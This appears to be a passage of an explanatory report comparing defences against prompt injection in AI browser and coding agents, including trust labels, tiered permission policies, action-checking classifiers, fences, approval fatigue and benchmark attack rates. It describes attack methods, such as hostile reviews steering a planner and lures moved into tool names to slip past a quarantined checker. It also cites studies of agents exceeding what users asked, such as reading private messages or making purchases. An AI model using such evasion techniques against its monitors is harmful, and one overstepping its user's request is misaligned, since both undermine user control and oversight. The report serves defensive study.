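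This advantage is reversed if the site's own script fetches and displays the advertisement, because INTACT then treats it as the site's content. An owner who knows where the advertisement appears could label it in either case. Iqbal says INTACT could be extended to track data that a script receives from outsiders, but he hasn't implemented this.

Provenance and labels could therefore work well together, with software hiding everything an outside script has written and the site's owner labelling only the strangers' text that the site itself delivers. Iqbal suggests using INTACT's record of each page to support other defences, but he didn't test such a combination.

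### Why the success rates aren't comparable

It would be a mistake to rank the systems by their attack success rates of 0%, 0.7% and 12.8%.

| System | Attack | What counted as success | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking | Instructions in GitLab issues | The agent reached one of 12 attacker goals | 17% | 0% |
| Prismata | Pop-ups on WebArena sites | The agent interacted with the pop-up | 85.5% | 0.7% |
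| INTACT | Notes and form fields on 1,091 real pages | The plan included a step caused by the attack | 73.1% | 12.8%, all subject to consent |

Getting an agent to click a pop-up is much easier than getting it to delete a GitLab project. The model in INTACT's test was also instructed to obey the attacker, while the other two tests relied on the attacks to persuade it. The tests also used different models and websites. *SPIDES* provides a common test for masking and two other defences, but doesn't include Prismata or INTACT.

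### If the site's owner is dishonest

All three systems assume an honest site owner. Nikolić and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that about half of internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with good reasons not to attack their visitors. They also argue that opening an outright malicious site is dangerous whether or not an agent hides parts of it. They suggest masking untrusted content on a list of trusted sites and using detectors or similar defences elsewhere.

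This is reasonable for a large booking site, but less so when an agent explores the web. The family hotel's own website might contain a planted instruction, and the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found was hostile from the start. A dishonest owner can leave the hostile text unlabelled or put it under a heading that suggests it belongs to the site, and INTACT would then treat it as first-party content. INTACT's planner would still consider each element separately, but the owner could put the instruction in a real link or form, which the agent could use without asking for consent.

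Even a site owner who means users no harm may not want to label the site accurately. *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), draft minutes of a discussion at the web standards body W3C, records one participant saying that a publisher who didn't want AI systems reading its site would mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Another participant pointed out that a browser can't tell a legitimate site's honest labels from a malicious site's false ones. An agent that relies on inaccurate labels can miss content it needs for its task or be exposed to an attack.

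Some site owners can already label untrusted content in a limited way. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites that offer tools to agents through WebMCP to add an "untrustedContentHint" to any tool that returns user-written text or external data. The hint applies to a tool's output rather than a region of the page, and it only signals that an agent should be careful. It would help an agent that fetches reviews through a booking site's tool, but not one that reads them on the page.

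*SPIDES* makes the choice of whom to trust more explicit by having the user keep a list of trusted sites, which can start from a public database of site reputations. The software follows the owner's labels only on those sites and treats everything on other sites as untrusted, so a small hotel that isn't on the list can't gain trust by labelling its own page. On a listed site, however, the software trusts unlabelled elements, so if an honest owner forgets to label the reviews, the planner is still exposed to them.

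## Choosing between allowing, isolating and blocking

A tiered policy is a rule that takes what the software knows about a page or an action and returns a treatment. The software usually knows the site and who can write on it, the user's task, the private data in the agent's context, the tools the agent can call, and perhaps a detector's score. The treatment is one of five tiers:

| Tier | Treatment of a page |
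|---|---|
| Allow | The planner reads the page and keeps all its tools |
| Restrict | The planner reads the page but loses some tools, data or accounts |
| Isolate | A quarantined model reads the page and returns typed answers |
| Ask | The software waits for the user to decide |
| Block | The software doesn't load the page |

A list of good and bad sites can't replace such a rule, because how much harm the hostile hotel review can do depends on which data and tools the agent reading it can use.

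### Permissions that stay fixed and permissions that change

A fixed policy sets the agent's permissions before the task starts and doesn't change them, whatever the agent reads. ceLLMate, the browser sandbox by Meng and colleagues, works this way. A hostile page can't loosen a fixed policy, but the permissions have to cover the whole task. If the user wants the agent to find a hotel and book it, the agent already has permission to pay while it is reading reviews.

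A reactive policy changes an agent's permissions once it has read something untrusted. SOPGuard, from Wang and colleagues, and Microsoft's FIDES both base the agent's permissions on the source of the data it has read. A reactive policy lets an agent do more at the start of a task, but it obstructs any task that requires reading strangers' text and then acting on it.

### Chrome's limits on sites and actions

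Google launched its browser agent, auto browse, in January 2026. In Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), a Google product director gives the example of a family asking it to compare prices on airline and hotel websites. The design that Parker had described the month before works as follows:

1. The planner proposes websites for the task. A gate, which sees no page content, decides which of their origins are relevant.
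2. The gate sorts the approved origins into two groups, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent may only read pages from read-only origins. On read-writable origins, it may also click and type.
3. Chrome hides embedded frames from all other origins, so the planner doesn't see an unrelated advertisement in a frame.
4. The planner reads the page and proposes an action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, and decides whether the action serves the user's goal.
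5. If the critic vetoes the action, the planner gets feedback and tries something else. After repeated failures, it can hand control back to the user.
6. If the agent or a page tries to open a new origin, a variant of the critic first checks that the origin is relevant. Chrome also applies an address rule to any web address the model has written.
7. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages.

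Separate permissions for reading and writing limit where stolen data can go. In the hotel search, the gate could let the agent read a travel blog but type only on the booking site. Text on the blog then couldn't get the agent to enter the guest's details in a form on the blog.

The critic should be good at stopping actions unrelated to the task. If the hostile review tells the agent to open the user's inbox, the critic can detect that a hotel search doesn't require this. But if the review persuades the planner to choose a worse hotel, the critic receives only a click on a hotel that costs under 150 euros, which appears to match the user's request. The critic doesn't receive page text, which makes it resistant to hostile instructions there but also unable to check the planner's reasons.

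Chrome's simpler first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it had no separate list of sites that the agent could read but not act on. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome read a page embedded from another site. This could be a result of the simpler version, or the gate may have classified the embedded page as relevant.

It is unclear whether Google has since added the read-only set. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) says that Chrome limits agents to origins relevant to the task, but doesn't mention separate sets for reading and writing. It also says that companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can apply their data-loss rules to agents as well as employees, and that Chrome's history marks the pages an agent opened in the background. According to Chrome Unboxed, Google has also begun offering auto browse on Android phones in the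 United States, with confirmations before sensitive actions.

### How often a critic is wrong

Parker and Berschadski give no error rates for Chrome's critic, but Anthropic has measured them for a similar one. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the actions of Anthropic's coding agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations, so neither the text of a hostile page nor the reasoning of a misled agent can sway it directly.

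The system sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the developer can review them later. Shell commands, web fetches and most other actions go to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

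A fast first check wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. A second check, in which the classifier reasoned about each stopped action, cut that share to 0.4%. The complete system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Chrome's critic could make the same mistake by treating a request to find a hotel as permission to book one.

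Some agents have had no comparable checkpoint. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, while Perplexity's Comet continued on its own once the user had started it.

### Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a fixed policy that closes routes by which data could leave. It doesn't depend on a model judging each action correctly. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page current in December 2026, it has these effects:

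| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web and may not display them in answers |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas | Off |
| File downloads for analysis | Off, but users can still upload files |
| Memory | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

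Reading stored pages avoids requests to the attacker's server, but those pages can still contain an injection, as can files the user uploads. The hostile review could therefore still bias the hotel recommendation. The user would also lose current prices and couldn't have the agent make a booking.

Connected apps can reopen a way for data to leak. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off every app, and the administrator decides which ones to keep. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid untrusted apps and to avoid letting trusted apps change anything an attacker might be able to see. For example, an agent could leak data by adding it to a calendar that outsiders can read.

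OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode in February 2026 to organisations with business, education or healthcare plans, whose administrators assign it to particular people (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). In June, OpenAI began offering it to individuals and small businesses, who turn it on themselves. This included free accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. OpenAI says most people don't need it and recommends it mainly for those at higher risk, such as executives and security teams.

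Individuals can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. Somebody who wants live hotel prices may turn it off in the same chat where ChatGPT will read strangers' reviews, which could contain injections. An injection in a stored page could also lead ChatGPT to suggest turning Lockdown Mode off.

OpenAI puts Elevated Risk labels on features whose network risks it thinks the industry hasn't fully solved. The labels don't restrict anything, and users decide for themselves whether to use the feature. For example, a developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label with an explanation of what the risks are and when such access is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove a label once its safeguards have made the feature safe enough for general use.

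### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple rule for deciding which permissions an agent can have together. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrusted input;
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

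An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without supervision. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also includes changes such as payments and deletions, so the rule covers some harm that doesn't involve stolen data.

Meta applies the rule to three hypothetical agents. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so its developer restricts C. The user must confirm every booking or payment, and the agent can't request web addresses it has composed itself. A research assistant reads the web and fills in forms, so its developer restricts B by giving it a browser without logins and as little private data as possible. A coding agent can change a company's internal systems, so its developer restricts A by filtering the data it reads according to who wrote it.

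The travel assistant still has all three properties whenever the user confirms an action. Its safety then depends on the user reading the confirmation request carefully, and Meta lists users confirming without checking as a way the design can fail. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover less serious effects of an injection, such as false information in an answer.

Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties during a session if the change breaks the attack path. For example, an agent could browse the web and communicate freely, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens an internal system. Whether this is safe depends on what private data the agent had at the start.

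### Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves under what conditions a change like this prevents leaks. The theorem compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. An injection adds a leak if it lets an attacker learn something that the reference agent would never reveal, no matter what the attacker sent it.

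This comparison doesn't count information that the user meant to share as a leak. Suppose a user has told an agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an email tricks the agent into sending the calendar, that isn't an added leak, because the attacker could have got it by requesting a meeting. If the email also makes the agent send a password-reset code, the code is an added leak.

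In the theorem, a fence is a rule in the software that approves the agent's tool calls. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the fence permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that such an agent has no added leaks under the paper's assumptions, whatever its plan and however the model interprets the hostile text. An injection can't cause a call before the agent has read it, and afterwards the software refuses every call it could cause. If the attacker can't see the refusals, they receive the same messages as they would from the reference agent. The proof checker Isabelle has confirmed the full proof.

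When the tool is withdrawn matters. In three examples, an agent with a messaging tool reads a hostile email and a secret, and its plan includes a separate step that withdraws the tool.

| Example | Order of steps | What an injection can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Email, secret, withdrawal | The secret |
| Middle fence | Email, withdrawal, secret | Private data the agent already held |
| Early fence | Withdrawal, email, secret | Nothing |

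Meta's example of an agent that switches properties follows the middle order. If the agent's first prompt contained the guest's name and email address, a hostile page could obtain them before the switch. The switch protects only data that the agent hasn't seen. A fence that acts automatically as part of the first untrusted read avoids this gap.

### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

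- Trusted software fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and then carries out its steps.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read passes through the software that enforces the fence.
- The attacker can't see refused calls.
- Each injection causes a single call, and the moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on a secret or on an earlier refusal.

Most browser agents don't meet the first assumption, because their models choose each action as they go. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, although withdrawing their tools would probably still prevent many leaks. It also doesn't cover an injection that cancels a booking without revealing anything.

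A strict fence also limits web searches. A page fetcher can leak data, so the agent would lose it after reading the first page of untrusted text. It could then read one hotel's reviews and no others. Using stored pages would let the agent keep reading safely, provided the attacker can't see which ones it reads. If the attacker can see the requests, the agent can leak a secret through its choice of pages, as in Paul's attack with links for each letter.

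The theorem also doesn't guarantee usefulness, since software that refused every call would satisfy it. For example, an agent can't reply to an email it has read if the fence has withdrawn its email tool. The software can safely return the tool in a fresh session, as long as everything the model has kept from the hostile text is cleared. If the software returns the tool for the user's next request in the same chat, the old email is still in the context and can cause the model to misuse the tool.

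### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval lets the agent act after it has read untrusted text. The software can approve either the use of a tool in general or one exact call, and this choice can affect whether the user's data leaks.

Suppose the agent needs to ask the hotel about parking, and the user allows it to send one message. If the approval covers only the tool, the injection in the hostile review can make the agent send the guest's details to the attacker first. The software then refuses the parking question because the approval has been used. If the user approves the exact recipient and text, the injection can at most make the agent send that message.

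In the paper's model, approving exact calls prevents injected messages from revealing anything through their content or order, as long as the language model doesn't keep obeying injections forever. Their timing can still leak information. If a secret happens to match the approved text, the injected call goes through and the message arrives one step early. An attacker who can time the agent precisely could then learn that the two match, though this hardly matters for a question about parking.

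An exact approval still requires the user to understand the action, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information they need may not be in the approval request. A request to confirm a booking can show the right dates and price but omit that a hostile review influenced the choice of hotel.

### Routing by trust label

Fences and other reactive policies depend on the software knowing which text is untrusted. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the software relies on labels to know this. The paper's system is for websites that offer tools to agents through the proposed WebMCP standard. An advertising script on such a site can also register a tool and hide an injection in its description or results.

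The browser gives each tool one of three labels:

| Label | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The tool has a verified origin and behaves as declared | The planner can use it directly |
| Yellow | The tool has a verified origin but may change something | A model checks its text briefly |
| Red | The tool has no legitimate origin, or the browser has seen it break its declaration | The software quarantines or blocks it |

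For example, a tool that claims only to read data is marked red if it contacts another server while running. The design asks the user only about red tools, to avoid frequent interruptions, but the researchers didn't test this part of the design.

The quarantined model inspects a tool's description before the planner sees it, and inspects the tool's results after it runs. Unlike the quarantined models that return typed answers, it lets the original text through if it finds nothing wrong. It works as a detector, so any attack it misses reaches the planner.

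| Defence | Successful attacks in descriptions | Successful attacks in results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Labels, with suspect text removed by fixed rules | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Labels, with a quarantined model reading the text | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels alone gave almost no protection because the advertising script shares the site's origin, so the browser gave its tools valid credentials and marked them as trusted. Almost all the protection came from removing or inspecting text. With the quarantined model, the agent completed 56 of 80 tasks during attacks on descriptions, compared with 61 of 80 with no attack and no defence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

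Tests with fixed attacks made the system look stronger than it is. When the attacker knew the quarantined model's instructions and received feedback, 15 of 16 attacks on descriptions succeeded, usually after one rewrite. The attacker moved the lure into the tool's name, and the planner chose the tool because the name suited its task. Lee and colleagues propose delaying every call until the software has checked all the text the agent can see, including names.

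Another of their tests shows why removing a tool isn't enough. A tool on one page planted an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. The attack succeeded 80% of the time with no defence and still 70% when the browser removed the tool, because the instruction remained in the agent's history. The rate fell to zero when the system also stopped trusting text the tool had left behind. This fits the theorem's requirement that a fresh session clear more than the agent's permissions.

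### One policy applied to three pages

The following policy combines several of these ideas. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it. Before the task, the software gives the agent only the data and tools it needs. It then goes through these rules in order for each page:

1. Block the page if it is on a list of known malicious sites or its address fails the address rule.
2. Ask the user before opening a bank, medical or other sensitive site. If the user agrees, open it in a fresh session and continue with the next rule.
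3. Isolate text that strangers could have written if the agent holds private data or can send messages, pay or delete things. Also isolate any page that the detector flags.
4. Restrict the agent if strangers could have written the text but rule 3 doesn't apply. The planner may read it, but the agent gets no private data or additional tools until a fresh session.
5. Allow everything else.

Every booking, payment or message also needs the user's approval of its exact content.

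In the hotel task, rule 3 applies if the context contains the guest's name and email address. A quarantined model scores the reviews, and the planner receives only the scores and the booking company's own prices. But the search needs only the city, dates and price limit, so the software can leave out the name and email address. Rule 4 then applies, and the planner can read the reviews itself. This is simpler than running a second model, and the context contains little that an attacker could steal.

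Ordinary code then checks the recommended hotel's city and price. If the user wants to book, the software starts a new session with the guest's details, the hotel's number on the booking site and the company's price. This session doesn't include the reviews or the planner's notes on them, and rule 3 keeps the reviews hidden on the booking page. The user approves the exact hotel, dates and price.

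**The unknown forum.** Suppose the user asks whether the hotel's street is noisy, and a search finds a forum the software doesn't recognise. No accountable owner vouches for the posts. An agent without private data can read the forum under rule 4, and the worst likely result is a wrong answer about the noise. If the detector flags the page, the software isolates it instead of blocking it, so a false alarm doesn't remove all the honest posts. If the agent is also connected to the user's calendar, rule 3 applies even without a flag.

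The policy works badly if the user wants the agent to install software by following a guide on the forum. Typed answers can't contain a whole guide, and an agent under rule 4 can't get the tools it needs to follow one. The user would have to approve each exact command, which requires patience and some technical knowledge.

**The bank page.** If the user asks the agent to check whether the hotel has refunded a deposit, Rule 2 makes the software ask first and open the bank page in a fresh session, so that no forum text carries over. The page may still contain untrusted text, even though a bank runs it, because anyone who sends the user a small payment may be able to write a message in its reference line. Rule 3 therefore hides the payment references, and the quarantined model returns only whether a refund of the expected amount has arrived. If the user also wants to make a payment, they approve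 the exact account and amount.

The user might still approve a fraudulent account number that the agent found in an email. Under the policy, the user makes fewer decisions, but some of the remaining ones are difficult.

### Approval fatigue

OpenAI and Brave worry that users will ignore frequent approval requests, a tendency known as approval fatigue. It weakens any policy that relies heavily on asking the user.

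Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

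These results are hard to dismiss, even though Anthropic used them to argue for its own product and the testers weren't risking their own files. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they exercise judgement when they can see what the agent intends to do.

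The figures also suggest that asking a person to check everything the classifier approves would add little. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of those. People might do better if they saw fewer requests, but the test didn't measure this.

Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about injections than about accidents. In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

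### Letting users write the rules

Letting users decide in advance can reduce the number of requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

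One group approved every action. A second group approved only the actions a model referred to them, which included all seven unwanted ones. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Method | Unwanted actions blocked | Average requests | Average time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
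| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the requests came, and they then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. Their approval rate was higher than that of the people asked to approve every action, even though they received far fewer requests, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Yan doesn't establish the full explanation, but people may have felt that their rules already protected them.

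The study is limited because the unwanted actions came from the agent itself rather than an attacker, and nobody could lose real money. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with its own rules after the original random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group's disadvantage was still statistically reliable relative to approving everything, but not relative to the model's referrals.

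Even an attentive user can't judge a request that doesn't show its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, the request showed a command without making its effects clear, as when a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script contains. These are reports of problems, so they don't show how often approval works.

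In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that people also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, their trust in the agent, the time they had and how tired they were.

This supports McKerchar's advice in *Inside the lethal trifecta* to approve safe, frequent actions automatically and ask people about rare, irreversible ones. Under the example policy, the user would get only one request during the hotel task, when the agent is ready to book. The request would show the hotel, the dates, the full price and whether the user can cancel. Developers would have to set most of the other rules, because users who can choose "ask" for everything may well do so.

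## What safety costs in usefulness

The example policy requires only one decision from the user about the hotel, but it has other drawbacks. The software may need a second model to read the reviews, a fresh session for the booking and rules that somebody has to write. The planner may also miss details that would have led it to a better hotel. A fair test of a defence has to count these drawbacks as well as the attacks it stops.

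### What to measure

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Benign utility | The share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking |
| Utility under attack | The share of the user's tasks the agent completes while it faces an attack |
| Attack success per attempt | The share of all attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal |
| Attack success per scenario | The share of test situations in which at least one attempt succeeds |
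| Money | Extra model calls, and the work of writing rules, labels or interfaces |
| Delay | Extra time per page or per task |
| Interruptions | How often the agent stops to ask the user something |

Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. An agent that refuses every task has a perfect attack success rate of 0%, costs little to run, finishes quickly and never interrupts anyone, so only its utility score shows that it is useless. The original SecAlign training came close to this on AgentDojo. An agent that asks permission before every click can score well on both security and utility if the test assumes a patient user who always answers correctly, but few people would put up with it.

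An agent can have a low attack success rate and still have low utility under attack. For example, if an agent abandons its task whenever it finds an injection, the attacker can't steal anything. But a rival hotel's owner could post one review containing an injection and stop every such agent that reads it from making a booking.

Prismata lowered its agent's task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points when there was no attack and raised it by 18.5 points when there was one. It would therefore increase the overall completion rate only if more than about 15% of tasks involved an attack like those in the test. But the main reason to use Prismata is to prevent harm, which the completion rate doesn't measure.

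### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives a success rate of 0.2% for a single attack attempt. The test came from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan and used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The reported figure is 2.0%.

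Rounding explains part of the gap. A rate reported as 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, which would give 2.2% after 15 attempts. The rest is probably because the attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and an attacker gains nothing by succeeding twice in the same one. Suppose, for example, that attacks never work in 96 of 100 scenarios and work 5% of the time in the other four. A single attempt still succeeds 0.2% of the time on average, but the chance of success within 15 attempts is only 2.1%.

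The formula becomes less accurate as the number of attempts grows. The table compares its predictions with published results for two older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results for Opus 4.5, and the technology news site VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was operating a computer through its screen without safeguards.

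| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

When easy and hard scenarios are mixed like this, the formula overstates how much repeated attempts help an attacker. They still help a lot, since Opus 4.5 resisted more than 95% of single attempts, but an attacker with 100 tries usually got through.

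The same clustering explains why the success rate per attempt can differ greatly from the rate per scenario. In a browser test with ten attempts per scenario, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, about 31% of scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 11 of 129 (8.5%) did, and in those 11, more than 40% of attempts succeeded. The rate per attempt describes a typical encounter with an attack, while the rate per scenario shows how many situations an attacker could exploit with some persistence.

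### How well models resist on their own

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its browser test counts both attempts and scenarios, with and without auto mode. Auto mode combines a detector that checks incoming text with a classifier that checks the agent's actions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for a revised set of 110 scenarios. All figures below are for models that reasoned before acting.

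| Model | Scenarios tested | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 129 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 110 | 2.09% | 7 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 110 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 110 | 0.28% | 2 | 0% |

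The often-quoted 31.5% for Opus 4.8 is therefore the share of attempts that succeeded. Attackers succeeded in 63% of scenarios. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8's own card gave a rate of 0.5% per attempt with safeguards, higher than the 0.08% in the later test with auto mode.

A larger or newer model isn't always more robust. Sonnet 5 resisted more attacks than Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 in this test. Opus 5.5, the most recent Opus model, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

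VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's API provides the model without the safeguards, so a developer who builds a browser agent on it shouldn't expect the figures in the last column.

Comparable figures for other companies are harder to find. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust against indirect injection and 99.99% robust against direct attacks on its ranking of instructions. The first score implies a failure rate of 2.87%, but comparing that with Anthropic's rates would require knowing how strong the attacks were and how many tries each attacker had. OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 is also hard to compare because it came from known attacks on connected apps, whereas Anthropic's testers attacked a browser.

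Google published no injection rate for Gemini 3, according to VentureBeat, and described its improvement only in words. Meta tested its guardrails on the AgentDojo benchmark rather than in a finished product. Combining a detector with a second model that audits the agent's reasoning cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

Gray Swan's benchmark offers a more direct comparison. Its enlarged version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. The rate for most of the other models was between 24% and 53%. The latest OpenAI model in the earlier, smaller version was GPT-5.6 Sol, against which an attacker succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with 15.

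Anthropic published these comparisons in its own system cards, and its models ranked first, but Gray Swan built the benchmark with British and American government institutes and several developers. Anthropic also leaves out models that the contestants had attacked directly, because attacks written for a particular model would make it look unfairly weak.

PromptArmor describes *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on the Gemini 4 Carbon model. This could mean that the model is very robust or that few people have tested it thoroughly. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding attacks that others miss.

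### What each defence adds and takes away

The next table shows results for the main kinds of defence. **The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.** Each row is most useful for comparing one agent with and without one defence.

| Method | Example | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Datamarking, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Attacks fell from about 60% to 3.1% | No loss on four language tests |
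| Training | Meta-SecAlign, Qwen3.6-27B | Attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.2% | Tasks fell from 89.7% to 87.6% |
| Removing injections | DataFilter, GPT-4o | Fixed attacks fell from 42.5% to 1.2%; an adaptive search reached 83% | Tasks fell from 81.4% to 79.4%; 17.5% more time |
| Detecting injections and checking actions | Auto mode, Opus 5 | Browser attacks fell from 3.7% to 0% of attempts | In Claude Code, a similar classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of harmless actions |
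| Sandboxing | ceLLMate | Blocked all 12 forbidden goals | 7% to 15% more time in a browsing test; someone must describe each site |
| Limiting addresses | Ban on composed addresses | Cut a possible leak from about 950 bits per request to under 5 | Some pages are out of reach |
| Typed answers | Bug-fixing agent, GPT-5.2 | Attacks fell from 98.9% to 0% | Tasks fell from 68.3% to 45.0% |
| Tracking data | FIDES, GPT-4o | No successful attacks | Tasks fell from about 84% to 50% |
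| Planning in advance | Baya | Steps towards the attacker's goal fell from 16.2% to 0% of cases | Tasks rose from 66.7% to 77.8%; twice the cost and almost four times the time |
| Masking | Untrusted Content Masking | Attacks fell from 17% to 0% | 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost |
| Restricting controls | Prismata | Attacks fell from 85.5% to 0.7% | Tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6% |
| Recording provenance | INTACT | Attacks fell from 73.1% to 12.8%, all needing consent | Consent requests in 10% of tasks; a median of 83 seconds to plan |
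| Asking the user | Claude Code testers | Refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | Frequent interruptions |

The methods in the table that reduce usefulness least mostly let the planner read the page and rely on a model to resist or recognise the attack. Several of the methods that reduce it more limit what the planner can read, which gives a firmer guarantee but loses information that some tasks need. The reduction varies so much between tasks that an average isn't very informative. With typed answers, the meeting-scheduling agent completed as many tasks as before, while the bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer.

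Isolation may be starting to reduce usefulness less. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes an extension of CaMeL to groups of agents that pass work to one another. The extension stopped every attack in one benchmark. In another, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of a system that safeguards each agent separately. That comparison doesn't count the tasks lost to the separate safeguards, so the total loss could be larger.

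### Do robust models still need isolation?

The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic. If a model almost never follows instructions on a hostile page, isolating it from the page may add little safety while making it fail more tasks and cost more to run.

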